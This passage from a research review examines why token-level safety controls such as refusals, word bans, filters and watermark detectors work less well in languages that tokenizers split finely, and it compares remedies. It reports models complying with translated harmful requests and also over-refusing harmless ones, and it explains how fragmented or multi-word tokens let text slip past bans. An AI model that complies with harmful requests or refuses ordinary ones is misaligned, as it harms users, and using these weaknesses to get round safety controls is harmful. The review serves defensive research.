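where "cross" means neurons found in the other language and "own" means neurons found in the same language. A rate of 1 would mean that the languages share the neurons completely. With the 419-language tokenizer, the rate was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, French reached 0.56 and Arabic 0.33, while Chinese changed little.

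But the models benefited no more from a second language than before. The researchers measured this benefit as the relative improvement in text prediction when a model trained on English as well as another language, such as Arabic. The average benefit for each of the four kinds of tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. With every tokenizer, French and German gained more from English, or lost less, than Arabic and Chinese did, so fragmentation can't explain that difference. The cause could be something other than script, since there were only two languages in each group.

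The study didn't measure refusals, and it included no language with little training data. A fairer tokenizer would not help English safety training transfer to Arabic if refusals behaved as text prediction did in this experiment, but it might if refusals depended on shared internal representations, as the refusal direction seems to.

### More vocabulary without more data

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) included such languages in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers on 31 languages and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of a text. Lower scores are better, and they can be compared across tokenizers because they don't depend on the number of tokens.

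Results varied more between tokenizers for languages with a smaller share of the training text (rank correlation −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training corpus made predictions worse in all 31 languages. Both findings support the view that vocabulary matters in its own right, although Meister and colleagues note that resource level overlaps with script in their set of languages.

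They then gave the languages with the least model training data the largest shares of the tokenizer's corpus. Predictions became worse, though they should have improved if fragmentation were the only problem. Tamil, which had received the largest share, worsened the most. Its bits per byte rose by 0.267, and still rose by 0.14 when no training text was repeated. Giving 30 languages equal shares also made predictions worse for the languages with little data.

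Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what all the new tokens mean. Each additional token needs its own embedding, and a whole-word token appears less often than the pieces it replaces. If they are right, a larger vocabulary for a language would help only when the training data grew with it. The models are small, and bits per byte measures text prediction, so the result doesn't show how refusals would change.

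### More safety data with the same tokenizer

Experiments that change the data and keep the tokenizer have measured safety directly. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful English requests into templates, translated these into as many as 60 languages and filled them with suitable terms. The table shows how often models complied, and how often they refused harmless requests built from the same templates:

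| Model | Complied, original English (%) | Complied, translated (%) | Refused harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

Uneven tokenization doesn't make unsafe answers inevitable. None of these models has a tokenizer that treats 60 languages equally, yet Qwen3.5 complied with almost no harmful requests and still answered most harmless ones. GPT-OSS is weaker evidence because it also refused many harmless requests. Llama did worst in English, which neither fragmentation nor scarce training data explains. Part of the difference between English and the other languages may come from the new terms in the templates. The results also depend on another language model's judgments of the answers.

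Neuwinger and colleagues also built training data in 44 languages from a separate set of requests. Adding this data to safety training, without changing the tokenizer, made models more resistant to harmful requests in languages other than English and reduced unnecessary refusals.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared two versions of a method that trains only the safety-related parts of a model that several languages share. When trained only on data from high-resource languages, Qwen3 8B still gave harmful answers to 23.39% of the requests in MultiJail, a multilingual test. Adding text in other languages improved the results of both Qwen and Gemma 2 9B on both of the study's tests.

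These results agree with the experiments on logit steering and prompt detection, in which more varied comments or translated examples made the controls work better outside English. In every case safety improved without a change to the tokenizer, so there is stronger experimental evidence that scarce training data weakens safety than that fragmentation does.

Adding training examples fixes the problem, but that doesn't prove that scarce data alone caused it. The examples could also teach a model to recognize harmful words in their fragmented form, in which case fragmentation would be part of the cause and more data would be compensating for it. The experiments don't show how many fewer examples a model with a better tokenizer would have needed.

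### An experiment that could decide

No published study appears to have trained models that differ only in their tokenizer and then measured their safety. The decisive experiment would vary the tokenizer and the data independently. Researchers could train the same model with two tokenizers, one that splits Tamil finely and one that mostly keeps Tamil words whole. They would then give each model safety examples either in English only or in English and Tamil. The explanations predict different results for the four models. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentage of harmful Tamil requests that each model refuses:

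| Main cause | Fine split, English examples | Fine split, Tamil added | Whole words, English examples | Whole words, Tamil added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce safety data | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Fragmentation | 50 | 55 | 85 | 90 |
| Each makes the other worse | 50 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

In the last row, Tamil examples add 10 points with the fine split and 30 points with whole words.

The amount of ordinary Tamil text in pretraining would have to vary too, since a model may fail to refuse simply because it handles Tamil poorly. Work by Meister and colleagues suggests that whole-word tokens could even do harm when this text is scarce. The researchers would also need to compare models at equal amounts of text as well as equal token counts. If only the token counts were equal, the model with the finer split would be trained on less Tamil text, and the effects of fragmentation and scarce data would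 again be mixed.

The safety test should have native speakers judge complete written answers rather than rely on average token probabilities, which depend on the tokenizer. It should also include harmless requests, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything, and ordinary comprehension questions, so that a nonsensical answer doesn't count as a safe one.

A version of this experiment that needs less compute is possible now, because Altıntaş, von Rad, Meister and their colleagues have all released models that differ only in their tokenizers. Another team could give each model the same English safety training and compare refusals in Farsi, Arabic or Tamil. These models have about a billion parameters and may be too small to learn reliable refusals, so finding a clear difference between tokenizers would be more informative than finding none.

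## Ways to make token-level controls work across scripts

Developers can try fixes without knowing whether fragmentation or scarce data does more harm. They must choose a new tokenizer before training a model, but they can change how an existing model samples text, give it more safety training or test it differently.

### Merges for the worst-compressed language

Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole corpus, which favours the languages with the most text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed only this rule. Before each merge, their program:

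1. counts the tokens each language currently needs for the same translated sentences;
2. picks the language that needs the most;
3. finds the most frequent pair in that language's part of the training corpus;
4. applies the merge to the text in every language.

Suppose English needs 30 tokens per sentence and Khmer needs 300. In the corpus, t + h occurs a million times and the Khmer byte pair E1 + 9E occurs 20,000 times. Ordinary BPE merges t + h because it is more frequent, while parity-aware BPE merges E1 + 9E because Khmer needs more tokens per sentence. It keeps choosing Khmer pairs until another language needs more tokens than Khmer. The finished tokenizer encodes text in the usual way, so other software doesn't have to change.

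The Gini coefficient measures inequality between languages and is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens for the same text. For two languages that need 30 and 90 tokens, it is 0.25. In a test with 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, parity-aware BPE reduced the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 and hardly changed the total number of tokens. A hybrid version, which makes the first half of its merges in the ordinary way, reduced it to 0.015. A version that uses preset targets instead of translated sentences to choose the language for each merge reduced it only to 0.040.

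To check for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. With the hybrid tokenizer, average scores rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the standard error. This is weak evidence that quality stays the same, because the models scored close to chance with either tokenizer in some languages, such as Bengali and Tamil.

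Equal token counts also don't make tokens meaningful, since the share of token boundaries that matched morpheme boundaries barely changed. In the example above, the first Khmer merge produces the two bytes that begin many Khmer letters, so masking that token would still block much of the script.

### A comparison in eleven languages

*Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared parity-aware BPE with three alternatives in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including English, Chinese and Tamil. The alternatives were ordinary BPE; MYTE, which replaces UTF-8 with byte codes for morphemes; and the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which has no fixed vocabulary and groups bytes into patches of varying length. The tokenizers' training text reflected the imbalance between languages on the web, with 604,793 English sentences and 236 Lao ones.

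The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same text for each method. For BLT, the table counts patches instead of tokens:

| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium, Latin-script languages | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 2.36 |
| Premium, abugidas | 2.18 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 3.38 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 72 | 82 | 269 | 42 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
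| English sentence completion (%) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Multilingual cause and effect (%) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

Parity-aware BPE removed the gap between Latin scripts and abugidas, but training took 28% longer and most task scores fell slightly. MYTE has a similarly low premium, but that is because it splits English into small pieces too. Most English words would then take several tokens, so banning a single token would fail in English as it does in Khmer.

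A larger vocabulary made parity-aware BPE less fair. When Lee and colleagues increased the vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, the gap between English and the other languages grew by 36%. Parity-aware BPE helps whichever language is worst off, but it doesn't stop English from gaining merges.

Lee and colleagues tested only base models because safety training doesn't change a tokenizer's fairness. Their study therefore leaves open whether a fairer tokenizer makes refusals, bans or filters more reliable.

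### Merges across spaces

Tokenizers can also save tokens by letting one token contain several words. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* describes a tokenizer that first learns ordinary merges, then learns merges that cross spaces. Its vocabulary is the same size as GPT-4o's, but it needs 6% fewer tokens for English and fewer for 161 of 204 languages.

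It needs 14% fewer tokens for English, 12% fewer for Hindi and 3% fewer for Marathi than a version of the same size without multi-word tokens, but 15% more for Khmer. Khmer has few spaces to merge across, and the multi-word tokens take up vocabulary entries that would otherwise hold pieces of Khmer words. The researchers also tripled the training text for 44 languages in which a later version still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer. That version then needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer in 33 more languages but lost that advantage in 8 others, because improving one language uses entries that another needs.

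Arnett and colleagues estimate that giving each language its own vocabulary size would further reduce the differences between single-language tokenizers of this kind. Training such tokenizers has also become much faster. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) reports cutting the training time for one method from 4.7 days to 603 seconds.

Merges across spaces, however, make word bans less effective. If " at school" is one token, masking " school" doesn't block that token. English would then have the same problem as Chinese and Thai, in which a token can already cross word boundaries.

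### Why a deployed model keeps its tokenizer

A model learns a separate embedding for every entry in its vocabulary. If a developer changes entry 500 from " school" to a Thai syllable, the model will still process it as " school" until further training changes the embedding. The rest of the model was also trained on the old token sequences. The developer would also have to replace any ban lists, token-level filters and watermark detectors that rely on the old tokens.

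Developers can shorten the retraining by choosing good starting values for the new embeddings or by training the converted model to imitate the original. According to *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, converting a model to bytes with these methods inevitably distorts its output. For example, the 27-billion-parameter byte model described earlier answered questions less reliably in languages missing from its continued training.

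Adding entries to a vocabulary is less drastic than replacing them all. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) describes Churchill and Skiena's proposal to add single-character tokens for scripts whose characters a vocabulary lacks. This wouldn't help Ukrainian, because modern vocabularies already contain all its letters but too few longer pieces of its words. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) gives a model a separate sub-tokenizer for each language. This makes token counts fairer, but the program must know in advance which language it will need.

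### From tokens to bytes during generation

A program can also leave the tokenizer alone and convert the model's predictions from tokens to bytes. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, prove that the probability of a text beginning with the string x is

P(x) = Σ P(t)

where the sum runs over all canonical token sequences t that cover x. A sequence covers x if its last token starts inside x and reaches the end of x or goes past it. The probability that b is the next byte is then P(xb) / P(x).

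Suppose a vocabulary consists of the single letters and the tokens "ca", "cat", "car" and "at". The tokenizer joins c + a first, then ca + t, ca + r and a + t. If the text so far is "ca", the calculation goes like this:

1. **List the sequences that cover "ca".** These are "ca", "cat", "car", "c" + "a" and "c" + "at".
2. **Remove the noncanonical ones.** The tokenizer always joins c and a first, so it never produces "c" + "a" or "c" + "at".
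3. **Add the remaining probabilities.** If the model gives "ca" a probability of 0.04, "cat" 0.10 and "car" 0.06, the total is 0.20.
4. **Repeat with each possible next letter.** Only the token "cat" covers the string "cat", so the probability of t is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. The probability of r is 30%, and all other letters share 20%.

If the program instead gave the model the token "ca" and asked for the next token, "t" would have a probability close to zero because of the partial token problem.

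ByteSampler, the program presented in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, makes this fast enough for long texts. A BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the program can check the pairs one by one. The covering sequences differ only near the end of the text, so the program needs to store only a small tree of alternatives. It works with the tokenizers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, among others, but not with those of Gemma 1 to 3.

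### Bans and preferences that apply to strings

Once a program can calculate the probability of a string, a ban no longer has to name tokens. Suppose a developer bans the string "cat". The simplest method is to mask the byte t whenever the text ends in "ca". But the program can also calculate the probability of the whole string w in advance and remove it from the first letter onwards. If x is the part of w written so far, the corrected probability of the next byte b is

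[P(xb) − P(w)] / [P(x) − P(w)]

as long as xb is still the beginning of w. For any other byte, it is P(xb) / [P(x) − P(w)]. The table compares the two methods, assuming that "c" followed by a letter other than a has a probability of 0.05:

| Text begins with | No ban | Mask on t after "ca" | Whole string removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.067 |
| ca and another letter | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
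| c and another letter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| Anything else | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.833 |

The mask is myopic in the sense described earlier, so it doubles the probability of "car". Removing the whole string instead raises the probability of every alternative by the same factor. In Hindi, removing the whole string would make the model less likely to write most of a banned word and then misspell its last letter.

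A string ban works the same way whether the word follows a space, shares a token with its neighbour or is tokenized unusually. It still misses inflected forms and other Unicode encodings of the word, and a ban on "cat" also blocks "catalogue". Removing whole strings would be slow with a long ban list, because the program needs the probability of every banned string wherever one could start. Backtracking over whole phrases, as the sampler for overused phrases does, also works on strings and doesn't need byte probabilities.

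An expert and an anti-expert can also steer a model at the byte level, so the three models do not need to share a vocabulary. One experiment used ByteSampler to steer the base model Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo 2 1B, one trained to follow instructions and one not. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small expert alone scored 51.9%. In principle, a developer could steer Llama with a Hindi expert whose tokenizer keeps Hindi words whole. DExperts does not allow this, nor does ALIGNBEAM for many words.

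Working in bytes would also make steering take effect late in a word and frequency penalties build up on common bytes, as described earlier for Hindi.

### What byte-level sampling costs

The extra computation ByteSampler needs depends on how long it works with bytes. Using it only where the prompt ends added an average of 0.72 tokens of computation in English and had no measurable effect on speed. Generating the whole answer byte by byte was slower by a factor of 4.9, which is close to the average number of bytes in an English token.

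The slowdown should be smaller for text that the tokenizer already splits finely. With MiniMax's tokenizer, Lao averages 1.39 bytes per token, so byte-by-byte generation would take only about 1.4 times as many steps. Wait times would still differ between languages, since the Hindi sentence about the school has more than twice as many bytes as its English translation.

The only results for a non-Latin script concern text prediction. Given random beginnings of Chinese documents, Qwen3 1.7B predicted the next character correctly 32.8% of the time with ordinary tokenization and 52.7% with ByteSampler. Neither the ByteSampler paper nor the one by Phan and colleagues tested a ban, a toxicity expert or any other safety control in any script, and the safety-control studies in earlier sections didn't use byte-level sampling.

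The method also needs the probabilities of thousands of tokens at every step, which hosted models rarely provide. For these models, only the developer could offer string-level controls.

### Safety training on fragmented prompts

If unusual token boundaries make refusals less reliable, safety training could include prompts that contain them. Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tried this in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* with five model families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They trained 55 versions with different settings.

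Li and colleagues tested two kinds of safety training. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt, gave no stable protection in any setting when they changed the random seed or the set of training prompts. Supervised training on example answers protected three of the five families, but only because the models also refused more harmless requests. They conclude that prompts like the ones they trained on are necessary in safety training but not sufficient. They trained only small added matrices, so training the whole model might work better.

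Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations of science questions had a similarly limited effect. It raised accuracy but did not make the model less sensitive to token boundaries.

### Safety training from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues keep the tokenizer unchanged and train on requests in 44 languages. They create these requests, like those in their test, by filling translated templates with harmful or harmless terms. Each harmful request therefore has harmless counterparts with nearly the same wording, which should teach a model to respond to the meaning.

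The researchers first trained models on refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instructions. They then used preference training on pairs of the model's own answers. The table shows percentages before training, after the supervised stage and after both stages. The first two columns of results come from a separate set of requests in 60 languages:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics solved |
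|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

All four models answered fewer harmful requests afterward, and they improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others. But their mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 percentage points. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that part of this drop may come from the quality of the general instructions in the training mix.

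Refusals of harmless requests ended lower than before in both Apertus models, slightly higher in Llama and much higher in Olmo. Llama's refusals rose more on OR-Bench, a separate test for excessive caution, from 4.6% to 24.8%. Both measures of caution are imprecise. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample of the new data, and the researchers' automatic judge labeled about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts harmful.

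These results are more encouraging than those of Li and colleagues, but that study used deliberately altered prompts, while the templates produce ordinary sentences. For a language such as Khmer, ordinary sentences may be more useful training data because the tokenizer splits them the same way it splits users' requests. A model can then learn to recognize harmful words as they normally appear in its input.

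### Editing weights instead of training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. It finds neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests, then changes the weights leading into these neurons so that a harmful request in a language with little training data activates them as an English one would.

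Let X hold the inputs to these neurons for harmful requests in the other language, S the inputs for harmless requests, and D the difference between the desired English activations and the current ones. The method finds the change in weights, ΔW, that minimizes

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖SΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term brings harmful requests closer to the English pattern, the second keeps harmless requests unchanged, and the third keeps the edit small. The researchers also restrict ΔW to a few independent directions so it doesn't fit the noise in a small sample. A formula gives the best ΔW in one calculation.

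With a single input and a single neuron, the solution is

Δw = xd / (x² + γs² + λ)

Suppose x = 1, d = 0.8, γ = 1 and λ = 0.1. If harmless requests don't use this input (s = 0), the edit is about 0.73 and closes 91% of the gap to English. If they use it as much as harmful ones do (s = 1), the edit is about 0.38 and closes less than half of the gap.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in eight languages. They report that it substantially reduced harmful answers in low-resource languages, with little effect on reasoning. The method could fail if a model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a language, because the edit then either does little or also changes the answers to harmless requests.

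### Proposals for measuring limits and thresholds

The two changes proposed here concern evaluation and need no new model. The first is to report limits and delays by amount of content instead of number of tokens. Tokenizer audits already compare languages using translations of the same text, and this approach would also work for a filter's delay, a buffer's size or a repetition penalty's window. A developer could divide a delay in tokens by the language's token premium, or multiply an English limit by that premium.

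An English limit of 100 tokens (about 500 characters) would become 1,170 tokens (620 characters) in Burmese and 191 tokens (170 characters) in Chinese, based on the ratios that Petrov and colleagues measured for cl100k_base.

Characters are easier to count than content, and character counts vary much less between languages than token counts, except in Chinese. They are good enough for comparing two filters on the same Burmese text. The premium is better for comparisons between languages if the developer measures it on the kind of text the control will process. However, with equal content limits, a user would wait about 12 times as long for a Burmese buffer to fill as for an English one.

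The second proposal is to set thresholds separately for each language. A developer would run a filter on harmless text, or a watermark detector on unwatermarked text, and choose the threshold for each language that makes the false alarm rate the same in all of them. Some evidence for this comes from watermarks, where separate thresholds raised one detector's average success rate from zero to 80%. STEAM makes a related correction by measuring how many green tokens human-written text contains in each language.

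Measuring the false alarm rate accurately takes a fair amount of text. If the measured rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 harmless examples and about 1 percentage point with 100. The program also has to identify the language, which is difficult for short, mixed or transliterated messages.

Setting a separate threshold for each language equalizes the false alarm rate but not the share of harmful text missed. If a filter recognizes little harmful Amharic text, it will still miss most of it at a threshold that keeps false alarms at 1%. Developers should therefore publish that share for each language alongside the false alarm rate.
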